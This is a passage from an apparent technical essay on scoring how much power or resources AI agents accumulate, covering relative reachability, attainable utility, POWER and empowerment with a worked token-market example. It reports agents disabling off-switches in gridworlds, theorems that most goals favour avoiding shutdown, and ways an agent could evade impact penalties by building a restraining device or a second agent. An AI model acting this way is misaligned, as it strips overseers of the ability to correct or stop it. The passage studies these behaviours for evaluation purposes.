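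If each auxiliary reward gives 1 for reaching a particular state and 0 otherwise, and the agent can reach that state only once, attainable utility is the same as reachability. Turner and colleagues instead used 30 reward functions, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. These functions contain no information about vases or boxes, yet in the box game five of them were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. This is probably because pushing a box into a corner lowers the optimal values of many reward functions at once, which makes those values correlated.

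Their penalty also differs from relative reachability in that it applies to gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains so that designers remain able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators has higher auxiliary values than one that waits, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with an off-switch, using the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, while agents penalized for absolute change left it alone.

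Comparing an action with a single step of inaction can miss such gains. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that the agent stays switched on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty reflects a difference of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Turner and colleagues found that their one-step version disabled the switch, while the version that compared futures nine steps long left it alone.

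An agent that stops gathering for one step can still pick up the next token afterwards, so a one-step comparison gives each token a score close to zero. To score accumulation, the evaluator has to compare futures in which the agent stops gathering for good.

### Scoring the agents at the gate

In an episode with a fee of 1, the minimal agent has no tokens left after paying, the prudent agent has two, and the misinformed agent, the shopper and the hoarder have four each. The market has six possible outcomes, since an agent can buy from one of the five shops or leave. The minimal agent can only leave. The prudent agent can also buy from the shop priced 1 or the one priced 2, and the other three can buy from any shop except the one priced 5.

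The prudent agent's position is the baseline here. With γᵣ = 1, every outcome has a reachability of 0 or 1. If we also use six auxiliary rewards, each equal to 1 for a different outcome and 0 otherwise, the attainable utilities equal the reachabilities. The scores then differ only in which changes they count.

| Agent | Outcomes in reach | Losses only | Absolute change | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
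| Minimal | 1 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0 |
| Prudent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformed, shopper, hoarder | 5 | 0 | 2/6 | 2/6 |

Relative reachability counts only losses, so it scores the five-token agents zero and gives its only positive score to the agent that gathered least. Counting only losses makes sense for side effects, where a lost option is damage. The absolute version can't distinguish an agent that is two tokens short from one that has two too many. To measure accumulation, the evaluator needs the column of gains, preferably with the losses reported beside it. A single total would also hide cases where an agent gains some options by giving up others, for example by spending its whole budget on administrator rights.

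The choice of baseline matters at least as much. From the start of the episode, an agent could still collect five tokens and reach five of the outcomes. Against that baseline, the minimal agent has lost 4/6, the prudent agent 2/6 and the five-token agents nothing, and no agent has gained anything. In any environment without chance events, an undiscounted count of gains since the start is always zero, because whatever an agent can reach later it could also have reached from the start, by first going to the later state.

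Discounting changes this, because holdings bring states closer. At the start, the shop priced 4 is seven steps away (five to collect tokens, one to pay the fee and one to buy). Just past the gate, the hoarder is one step away from it, so with γᵣ = 0.9 the shop's reachability has risen from 0.48 to 0.9. The prudent agent's useful tokens also bring shops closer, so it shows gains too.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent collects nothing, fails at the gate and reaches none of the six outcomes. The gains are 1/6 for the minimal agent, 3/6 for the prudent agent and 5/6 for the others. Stepwise inaction with long futures gives the same totals, because each token opens one more outcome and adds 1/6 to the score. With either baseline, the measure becomes another count of tokens, so the third token, which the task justifies, scores as much as the fifth.

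A designer who used this score as a training penalty would run into the same difficulty. Suppose the penalty is λ times the share of the six outcomes that an agent can reach, averaged over the possible fees. The third token raises the prudent agent's return by 0.05 and opens one more outcome on average, so once λ exceeds 0.3, the agent stops at two tokens and fails at the gate one time in ten. The shopper gains 0.30 by taking five tokens instead of two, and the extra tokens open three more outcomes, so it keeps taking five until λ passes 0.6. When λ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the penalty therefore makes the prudent agent less careful without changing how many tokens the acquisitive shopper takes.

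These measures separate reserve from excess only if the baseline already includes the reserve, so an evaluator still has to calculate the reserve. They add a way to express the surplus by its possible uses. If the shops priced 3, 4 and 5 all raised their prices to 10, the hoarder's two extra tokens would give it no new options and its gain would be zero. Surplus keys in a maze with no locked chests left would also score zero. A low score on reach therefore doesn't rule out hoarding, because some agents hoard things that are of no use to anyone.

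The evaluator must also decide which states count as different. The six outcomes leave out how many tokens the agent has at the end. If we count leftovers, there are 15 end states, such as "bought from the shop priced 1 with three tokens left", and agents that leave the gate with different numbers of tokens have no end state in common. The hoarder has then lost all three of the prudent agent's end states, so it scores 3/15 on losses alone, the same as the minimal agent. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, even those nobody cares about, such as finishing with exactly one spare token. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights for the states people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback.

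Auxiliary rewards raise a similar question. Suppose each one gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The five-token agents can do better than the prudent agent only when one of their two extra outcomes is the best of the five, which happens two times in five. A single random reward would miss the surplus 60% of the time, and five would all miss it about 8% of the time. Averaging over the whole distribution of rewards removes this element of chance and leads to POWER, but it does not solve the problem of the baseline.

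### Penalising gains in the agent's own goal

Turner later proposed a penalty on gains alone. He conjectured that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes because they gain power in order to pursue those goals. An agent clever enough could also get round auxiliary rewards. For example, it could build a device that holds it back whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal, so that its auxiliary values stay flat while it becomes far better at pursuing its own. In 2020 he therefore suggested replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's primary reward and counting only increases:

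λ · max(E[V∗(s′)] − E[V∗(s″)], 0) / (V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅))

V∗ and Q∗ are the optimal values under the primary reward, s′ is the state that follows the action, and s″ is the state that follows doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent would give up by doing nothing for one step. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from vanishing when one step makes little difference, as it did in the off-switch gridworld. There, an agent trained with the new penalty disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, while the one-step auxiliary version had done so at any λ up to 1.

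Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on earlier ways to limit an AI system's impact, objected that under this proposal an agent could build a second agent to pursue its goal and have the second restrict the first. The first agent's own attainable value would not rise, so it would incur no penalty while the second agent gained power. Turner accepted that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the measure. Another objection is that, for a perfect planner in a predictable environment, if the denominator is constant, penalizing changes in the agent's own attainable value amounts to penalizing it for reaching states that are good for its goal. That limits how well it does its task, which may not be the same as limiting its power.

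The gate shows a more basic problem for scoring accumulation. Under the task's reward, only the first three tokens add value, so the penalty applies only to the prudent reserve and misses the excess. If the evaluator knew that the shopper wanted the good priced 4, the shopper's fifth token would show a gain of 0.35. But Turner's formula uses the reward the designers specified, and the shopper is a problem because it learned a different one.

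Turner returned to side effects in his thesis, which treats the problem as a game between a human and an AI system. The system doesn't know its objective at first, and the human reveals it later. Until then, the system acts to do well on average over the plausible objectives. This gives it a clear reason to keep options open, and at the gate it can also justify gathering tokens. Suppose the designers will announce which of the five goods they want once the agent is past the gate, and each good is equally likely and worth 0.5. The fourth and fifth tokens each raise the chance that the agent can buy the chosen good by 0.2, which is worth 0.10, and each costs 0.05. The prudent reserve in that game is therefore five tokens, and the hoarder has no excess.

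### A test of scale in SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in small gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger environment for testing side effects. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying living cells. It earns rewards for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells, but none for leaving the green patterns alone. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so the comparison uses averages over many possible states.

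Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, so a reward that assigned a random number to each one would be too hard to learn. Instead, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to summarise each observation as a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning the action values for this reward. The agent then trained with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent trained for the same 5 million steps with the same algorithm and no penalty. One of the four tasks ran for a million steps longer.

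| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, with random spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

On the task with spawners, the penalised agent caused fewer side effects and earned more reward, which is surprising because a penalty can't improve the reward of an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning. It did worst on the removal task, where it eliminated only a quarter of the side effects. Agents trained with a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value caused far fewer side effects on that task but earned less reward. On the task with spawners, they usually earned no reward.

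Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld results, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also tested the agents on their training levels. When they continued three runs to 15 million steps, side effects fell further on three tasks but rose by 17% on the task with spawners.

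They also tried the task's own reward as the auxiliary reward. Side effects were about as high as without any penalty, because changes in the agent's ability to do its task did not track the damage to the green cells. This doesn't test Turner's gains-only formula, but it suggests that a penalty based on the agent's own goal would do little to protect things unrelated to that goal.

These results are not direct evidence about accumulation, because a SafeLife agent has no inventory and the score covers only the green cells. A single number learned from random play might also fail to reflect holdings. At the gate, an agent that stopped collecting at random points would seldom carry five tokens, so the autoencoder would probably not learn to represent them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same form of penalty to language-model agents,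 replacing the auxiliary values with scores from weaker overseers and adjusting λ during use to hold the rate of violations near a chosen target. A test of accumulation would need an environment in which agents can store things, a baseline agent that holds a prudent reserve, and separate records of the options each agent gains and loses.

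## POWER: the average value of a state over many goals

POWER replaces a handful of auxiliary rewards with a distribution over rewards. Turner and colleagues, who defined it, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder to pursue.

### Building the definition

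In this setting, a reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that reward at each step it spends in the state. An agent that reaches a final state, such as "bought from the shop priced 2", stays there and collects its reward forever.

The calculation of POWER begins with the optimal value of a state, averaged over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Suppose the agent is in a final state, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If the final state's reward is R, the value of staying there is R + 0.9R + 0.81R + …, which adds up to 10R, so the average optimal value is 5.

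That figure is a poor measure of power for two reasons. It includes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1 (at γ = 0.99 it is already 50). Subtracting the present reward leaves 4.5. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, here 1/9, gives 0.5. The full definition is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V∗(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where the expectation runs over reward functions and V∗ is the optimal value under each of them. The discount weights on future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns a discounted sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step, from the next step onwards, of an agent that plays perfectly for whichever goal it receives. With rewards between 0 and 1, it also lies between 0 and 1.

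Now suppose the agent can move in one step to any of n final states. Under every reward function, its best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay. The optimal value minus the present reward is then γ/(1 − γ) times that highest reward, and the factor in the definition cancels the fraction. What remains is the expected maximum of n random numbers. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that all n are below x is xⁿ, so

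POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

An agent in the market is one step from its final outcomes. After a fee of 1, the minimal agent can only leave, so its POWER is 1/2. The prudent agent can leave or use either of two shops, so its POWER is 3/4. The misinformed agent, the shopper and the hoarder can leave or use any of four shops, so their POWER is 5/6. The table gives the value for every number of tokens. Its last column averages over the three possible fees and treats failure at the gate as a single final state.

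| Tokens collected | Outcomes in reach after a fee of 1 | POWER after a fee of 1 | Added by the last token | POWER averaged over fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | – | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.777 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.818 |

POWER rises with each token, by a smaller amount each time. The third token completes the prudent reserve and the fourth does nothing for the task, but there is no break in the columns between them. To score excess, an evaluator has to subtract the prudent agent's POWER, which gives +0.083 for the five-token agents and −0.25 for the minimal agent. As with reachability, the evaluator has to work out the reserve first.

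POWER also does not measure whether the agent succeeded. An agent that passes the gate with nothing left and one that fails there each have one possible future, so both score 1/2.

Unlike relative reachability, POWER does not change when leftover tokens are counted as part of the final state. Counting them split the market into 15 end states, so relative reachability showed a loss that the hoarder had not really suffered. But each agent still has one, three or five end states in reach, and with independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER depends only on that number.

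Each additional option raises POWER by less, so differences are hard to detect in larger environments. An agent with 1,000 final states in reach has a POWER of 0.9990, and one with 2,000 has 0.9995. Doubling the options raises the score by only 0.0005, which sampling error can easily hide. Solving the formula for n gives POWER/(1 − POWER), which an evaluator can report as an equivalent number of options. This number is 3 for the prudent agent and 5 for the hoarder.

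### The discount factor

The discount factor dropped out of the gate calculation only because the final states were one step away. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it stays. An agent can remain where it is, or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave again at once. With uniform rewards its POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

For γ near 0, POWER is 2/3, the same as for a state with two final states to choose from. For γ near 1, it falls to 7/12, because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can spend only every other step there.

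If we score the agents at the gate while they are still collecting, a badly chosen γ can reverse the ranking. With γ near 0, POWER depends on how many states are one step away. An agent with fewer than five tokens can take another or stop, so it scores 2/3. An agent with five can only stop, so it scores 1/2, and the hoarder ranks as the least powerful. With γ near 1, an agent with one token can still collect the other four, so already having them gives no advantage. POWER is therefore informative about holdings only once the agent can no longer replace them, as with the value of removed tokens.

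The same caution applies to anything an agent can pick up and put down freely. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. If an agent can grant itself a permission in one step and drop it in the next, then at γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, holding the permission changes its POWER by at most 0.01. An auditor would still care whether the agent holds the permission, because a careless command does harm only if the rights are already active.

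Edouard Harris's POWERplay, an open-source toolkit from 2022, shows how the discount factor affects POWER in gridworlds. It draws many reward functions, finds the optimal values for each, and averages them to estimate the POWER of every square. In a maze, an agent with a short planning horizon had the most POWER at junctions, where it could move in several directions. As the horizon lengthened, high POWER concentrated in fewer, more central squares. Two evaluators using different discount factors could therefore disagree about whether an agent was heading for a position of power. The natural choice is the discount factor the agent trained with, and repeating the estimate with a higher one would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

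### The distribution of goals

POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution is concentrated on one reward function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

The uniform distribution is a common choice, but the choice of distribution affects how much extra options are worth. Suppose instead that each outcome is either satisfactory, with a reward of 1, or worthless. An agent with n outcomes in reach has a POWER of 1 − 0.9ⁿ if one outcome in ten is satisfactory, and 1 − 0.1ⁿ if nine in ten are.

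| Distribution of rewards | Minimal (1 outcome) | Prudent (3 outcomes) | Five tokens (5 outcomes) | Gain from the two surplus tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten satisfactory | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.410 | 0.139 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| Nine in ten satisfactory | 0.900 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The agents rank in the same order in every row, but the surplus looks substantial for goals that are hard to satisfy and negligible for easy ones.

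Suppose the distribution contains only the task's own goal, with every state beyond the gate worth 1 and failure worth 0. POWER on arrival at the gate is then the chance of passing, which is 0.7 with one token, 0.9 with two and 1 with three or more. Because this score levels off at three tokens, any POWER that the fourth and fifth add under the broader distribution comes from goals that concern the shops. An evaluator can also use a narrower distribution made up of goals that the agent's owners might plausibly give it later. For a travel-booking agent, these would include booking trains and cancelling hotels but not running a server. The evaluator should fix the distribution before seeing any scores, since anyone who picks the goals afterwards can make the surplus look large or small.

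### Agents that are not optimal

POWER assumes perfect play, which can produce odd verdicts. There is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, as Turner and colleagues observe, but it seems wrong to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix they therefore define a variant for agents with limited knowledge or skill:

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[ V^pol(s′) ]

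Here pol is a function that takes a goal and returns the policy this agent would follow if that were its goal, and V^pol is the value of that policy from the next state, s′. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

In their example, an agent is at a fork. The left branch leads to two final states, both easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by one specific action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing acts at random and has a POWER of 1/2. Once it has explored enough to know three of the five final states, its POWER is 3/4. If it could solve the whole environment, its POWER would be 5/6. The partly informed agent has more POWER on the left branch, where it knows two final states instead of one, even though ordinary POWER is higher on the right branch, which has three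 final states instead of two.

This variant depends on the agent as well as its position, so it can give different scores to agents with equal holdings. Suppose the hoarder walks past every shop whatever goal we give it. Its policy is then the same for all goals, and its POWER in this sense is 1/2, no higher than the minimal agent's. The misinformed agent plans well and would buy whatever its assigned goal required, so with the same four tokens it scores 5/6.

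To compute the variant, an evaluator needs to know how the agent would pursue goals it doesn't have. The evaluator can give a language model each goal as an instruction. A network trained on one reward can't take instructions, and retraining it for each goal would measure the training procedure as much as the agent. The variant also mixes holdings with competence. A clumsy agent with administrator rights over a hospital's records would score low, although anyone who took over its account could use those rights. Ordinary POWER describes the holdings better, and the variant describes what this agent could do with them.

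### Other agents

POWERplay also handles two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI system. They move on a small grid, and each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. The human agent learns its policy first, and the AI agent then learns its best response, on the assumption that AI systems adapt faster than people. Harris varied how closely the two agents' rewards were correlated. Even when the rewards were unrelated rather than opposed, positions that gave the AI agent more POWER tended to give the human agent less. Some of this conflict comes from the design, which makes each agent's reward depend on the other's position.

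One agent's POWER need not come at another's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed. Each of them then has complete power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't give way.

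Suppose two agents share a supply of six tokens and each faces a fee of 1. If both take three, each has a POWER of 3/4. If one acts first and takes five, its POWER rises by 0.08 to 5/6, and the other agent's falls by 0.25 to 1/2. An evaluator who scores only the agent that took five would miss the other's larger loss, so it makes sense to compute POWER for every agent that draws on the same resources.

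### Whether agents tend to seek POWER

Scoring an agent with POWER requires only the definition, but Turner and colleagues also set out to prove that agents with most goals have reason to seek it. To define "most", they take any reward function and reassign its values among the states in every possible way. One state tends to have more POWER than another if it has more in at least as many of these reassignments as the other does. They prove that this holds whenever the futures reachable from the first state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from the second.

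The market with 15 end states shows why. The prudent agent's three end states and the hoarder's five do not overlap, so some goals favour the prudent agent, such as leaving with exactly two tokens. Swapping the rewards of the prudent agent's three end states with those of three of the hoarder's turns any such goal into one that favours the hoarder. This pairs each goal that favours the prudent agent with one that favours the hoarder, so at least as many goals favour the hoarder.

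A companion theorem shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to head for larger sets of states in which they could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost ends on one final screen, while a player that stays alive can still reach thousands of other states in which it could settle. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. If shutdown is a final state, most reward functions favour avoiding it for the same reason.

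An action can lead to more POWER without being the best choice for most goals. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues compare an action leading to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one leading to a state with 2/3. The first state lets the agent settle in any of three places, and the second in only two of them. With uniform rewards, the action with less POWER is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because the other action is a detour unless the agent wants the third place. Getting the fifth token is a similar detour. With a posted fee of 1, the market offers at most five affordable outcomes, and the agent needs the fifth token only to buy from the shop priced 4.

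Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. The gate example suggests that counting goals may not settle whether this is true, because the count depends on which end states are treated as different. Suppose the posted fee is 1, tokens are free, and an agent holding three is deciding whether to take more. If end states that differ only in leftover tokens count as different, stopping leads to three end states and taking more leads to nine, so taking more is better for three in four random goals. If only the purchase counts, just two goals in five need more than three tokens.

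Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this dependence on counting. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander around but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Anyone who accepts that conclusion could easily remedy shutdown avoidance by teaching agents about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike gives up the kind of argument that made a single shutdown state look unattractive. The objection is fair. A defender could assume that similar states have similar rewards, but that assumption would need a separate argument.

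The same problem affects POWER as a measurement. Suppose ten shops selling identical biscuits replace the shop priced 4. The five-token agents can now reach 14 outcomes, and their POWER rises from 5/6 to 14/15, although they have gained nothing anyone would want. Giving identical goods the same random reward restores 5/6.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling its goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options would not make it more likely. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, which makes some shufflings more likely than others. But they think it may still be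 hard to specify a reward function that creates no bad incentives. An average over random goals measures how useful a position would be for pursuing them, and an evaluator can use it without claiming that the agent might have had any of those goals. Thorstad's objection applies only if someone uses the average to forecast behaviour.

One power-seeking theorem directly concerns resources. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, in which an agent moves resources around to maximise the total value of all the regions. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so when the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the result depends on how much weight designers give to the region where humans live. If the weight is large enough, the agent would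 bring resources into that region. He also suggests bounding the agent's utility, which would make such transfers less attractive. The gate task has such a bound, since passing is worth 1 however many tokens are left over.

In Krakovna and Kramar's result for trained agents, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This fraction is a share of goals, whereas POWER is an average value, although the fraction looks like the POWER of a state with n reachable outcomes. A POWER of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine goals in ten favour gathering.

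Their argument also doesn't transfer easily to tokens. Suppose an agent was trained while the market was shut, so its training is consistent with any rewards for the goods. Shuffling those rewards among the shops changes which good the agent wants but not how much it wants it. If no good is worth more to the agent than 0.05, the cost of one token, no shuffling justifies gathering a fourth token. In the shutdown setting, the agent can collect a small reward repeatedly until it adds up, whereas a purchase at the market gives a reward only once. Turner reports in his dissertation that the share of parameter settings leading to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. The incentive to gather two spare tokens could therefore be weak even if the incentive to take over a company's whole network were strong.

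Tarsney assumes almost nothing about an agent's goals. He describes each position by the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent could bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the first. All-purpose resources such as money may come close to improving the agent's prospects in every direction, in which case practically any agent with preferences would choose to have them. Tarsney admits that this argument relies on considerable idealisation, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

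He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices in this way unless we know more about the distribution of goals. His example compares two positions with six possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/5. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/8, leaving the others at 1/8 each. An agent that values five outcomes at 1 and the sixth at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 7/8 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/5 from the first and 3/8 from the second. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.57 for the first position and 0.59 for the second, but it can rank them only because someone has already chosen the uniform distribution.

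Tarsney expects his positive results to predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He thinks they may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things the agent might want. Most agents that evaluators test today gather a few tools or permissions and are far from having near-absolute power.

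In the gate example, if outcomes differ only by purchase, the five-token agents can do everything the prudent agent can, so they have at least as much POWER under every distribution of goals. But an agent that gives up money for access to a server gains some options and loses others, so whether it has more POWER may depend on the distribution. Computing POWER under several plausible distributions would reveal such cases. If the order changes from one distribution to another, the evaluator should report the two positions as unranked.

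## Empowerment and counts of attainable goals

POWER can rank two positions only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that needs no goals. They called it empowerment and defined it as the capacity, in bits, of the channel whose input is a sequence of the agent's actions and whose output is the state some steps later. This capacity is the most that an observer of that state could learn about which actions the agent took.

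### From actions to bits

The calculation starts from the mutual information between an action A and a later state S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and an equally likely choice among eight things has 3. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. This remaining uncertainty comes from chance alone. Empowerment is the largest difference between the two terms over all ways of choosing actions, including random ones.

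In a deterministic world the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the agent makes every outcome it can reach equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of distinguishable outcomes. The table gives empowerment at the gate, where n is the number of market outcomes the agent can reach.

| Tokens collected | Outcomes in reach after a fee of 1 | Empowerment after a fee of 1 | Added by the last token | Empowerment averaged over fees |
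|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.32 | 2.18 |

The prudent agent has 1.58 bits after a fee of 1, and the misinformed agent, the shopper and the hoarder each have 2.32 bits. As with POWER, an evaluator has to subtract the prudent agent's score to get the excess, which is 0.74 bits.

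Empowerment has a practical advantage over POWER in large environments, because doubling the number of outcomes always adds exactly 1 bit, whereas POWER barely changes once the number is large. But empowerment is easier to inflate. Replacing the shop priced 4 with ten identical biscuit shops raises a five-token agent's empowerment from 2.32 bits to 3.81. Empowerment has no rewards to adjust, so the evaluator must decide which outcomes count as the same before counting them.

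Empowerment also depends on the number of steps over which it is measured. While the agents are still collecting, one-step empowerment is lowest for the hoarder, as is POWER at a low discount factor. Both are therefore informative about holdings only once collecting is over.

### What the agent's own policy does

A five-token agent reaches the full 2.32 bits only if it picks among its five outcomes uniformly at random, which no agent with a goal would do. The random choice serves only to measure how much influence the position allows. If we replace it with the choices the agent actually makes, the same formula gives effective empowerment, which describes the agent's behavior.

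For our five agents the effective value is zero, because each always takes the same action in a given state, so its action tells an observer nothing new. To get a nonzero value, an evaluator has to vary the goals. Suppose each agent, once in the market, receives an instruction naming one of the five outcomes that four tokens can reach, chosen at random. A five-token agent that obeys has 2.32 bits. The prudent agent can't afford the goods priced 3 and 4 and leaves when told to buy them, so it leaves three times in five and has 1.37 bits, slightly less than its capacity. A hoarder that ignores the instruction and walks past every shop has zero bits.

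Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built an estimator of effective empowerment, called EELMA, for agents that read and write text. The quantity it estimates is

E(π) = average over states s of I(a; s∗ | s)

where a is the action the policy π takes and s∗ is a state a random number of steps later. In a small game, an evaluator could estimate this by counting how often each action led to each later state. Counting breaks down in text, because two descriptions of the same position look like two different states.

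EELMA avoids the problem in five steps:

1. Collect transcripts and sample triples from them: an observation, the action taken, and an observation from later in the same transcript.
2. Turn each text into a short list of numbers with a pretrained language encoder, adjusted during training, so that paraphrases end up close together.
3. Train a network to pick the true later observation out of a batch of decoys, given only the current observation.
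4. Train it to do the same given the current observation and the action.
5. Subtract the score from step 3 from the score from step 4, and average over the triples.

Steps 3 and 4 use contrastive objectives, which train the network to tell true pairs from false ones. With enough decoys, the score in step 4 approaches log[P(o∗ | o, a)/P(o∗)], where o is the current observation and o∗ the later one. The score in step 3 approaches the same expression without the action. Subtracting the step 3 score from the step 4 score cancels P(o∗) and leaves log[P(o∗ | o, a)/P(o∗ | o)], whose average is the mutual information. The estimate therefore measures how much knowing the action improves prediction of o∗.

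With a limited number of decoys, each score contains an error, and the two errors need not cancel, so the estimate can be negative even though true mutual information never is. Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games where they could also count true states: a grid with boxes in the way, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks. The rank correlation between estimate and count was 0.80 to 0.94. Rewording the observations raised the typical error of counting to 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. But an appendix reports that rewording cut EELMA's mean estimate for the puzzle to 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295. Asking a language model to score the states was worse, overestimating empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25.

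### Competence or acquisition?

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a measure of general capability, and most of their evidence concerns how well it predicts task performance. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and performance also fell. Giving agents more memory raised both the estimate and performance.

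They then applied EELMA to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modelled on real ones. On the code-hosting, forum and shop-administration sites, the correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was 0.83 to 0.94, though each figure rests on only four models. The two were unrelated on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Over all 16 pairs of model and site, the correlation was a modest 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited.

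The second benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. In its airline tasks, three Qwen2.5 models of increasing size scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, and their rewards rose in the same order. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order of the scores reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid tool calls, each call produced its own error message, and EELMA counted the variety of messages as influence.

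An evaluator can't use these scores as they stand to measure acquisitiveness, because a skilled agent that takes only what it needs would outscore a hoarder that gets lost. Song and colleagues adapt a proof that empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward over many goals, which also suggests that the scores reflect skill. The proof assumes that an agent's current actions eventually stop affecting its position, which is false wherever purchases are final, as in the market. Song and colleagues also caution that high empowerment need not mean that an agent seeks power.

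Testing the same agent with different holdings is one way to remove competence from the comparison. An obedient agent had 1.37 bits in the market with two spare tokens, and would have 2.32 with four. Its skill is the same in both cases, so the 0.95-bit difference comes from the tokens.

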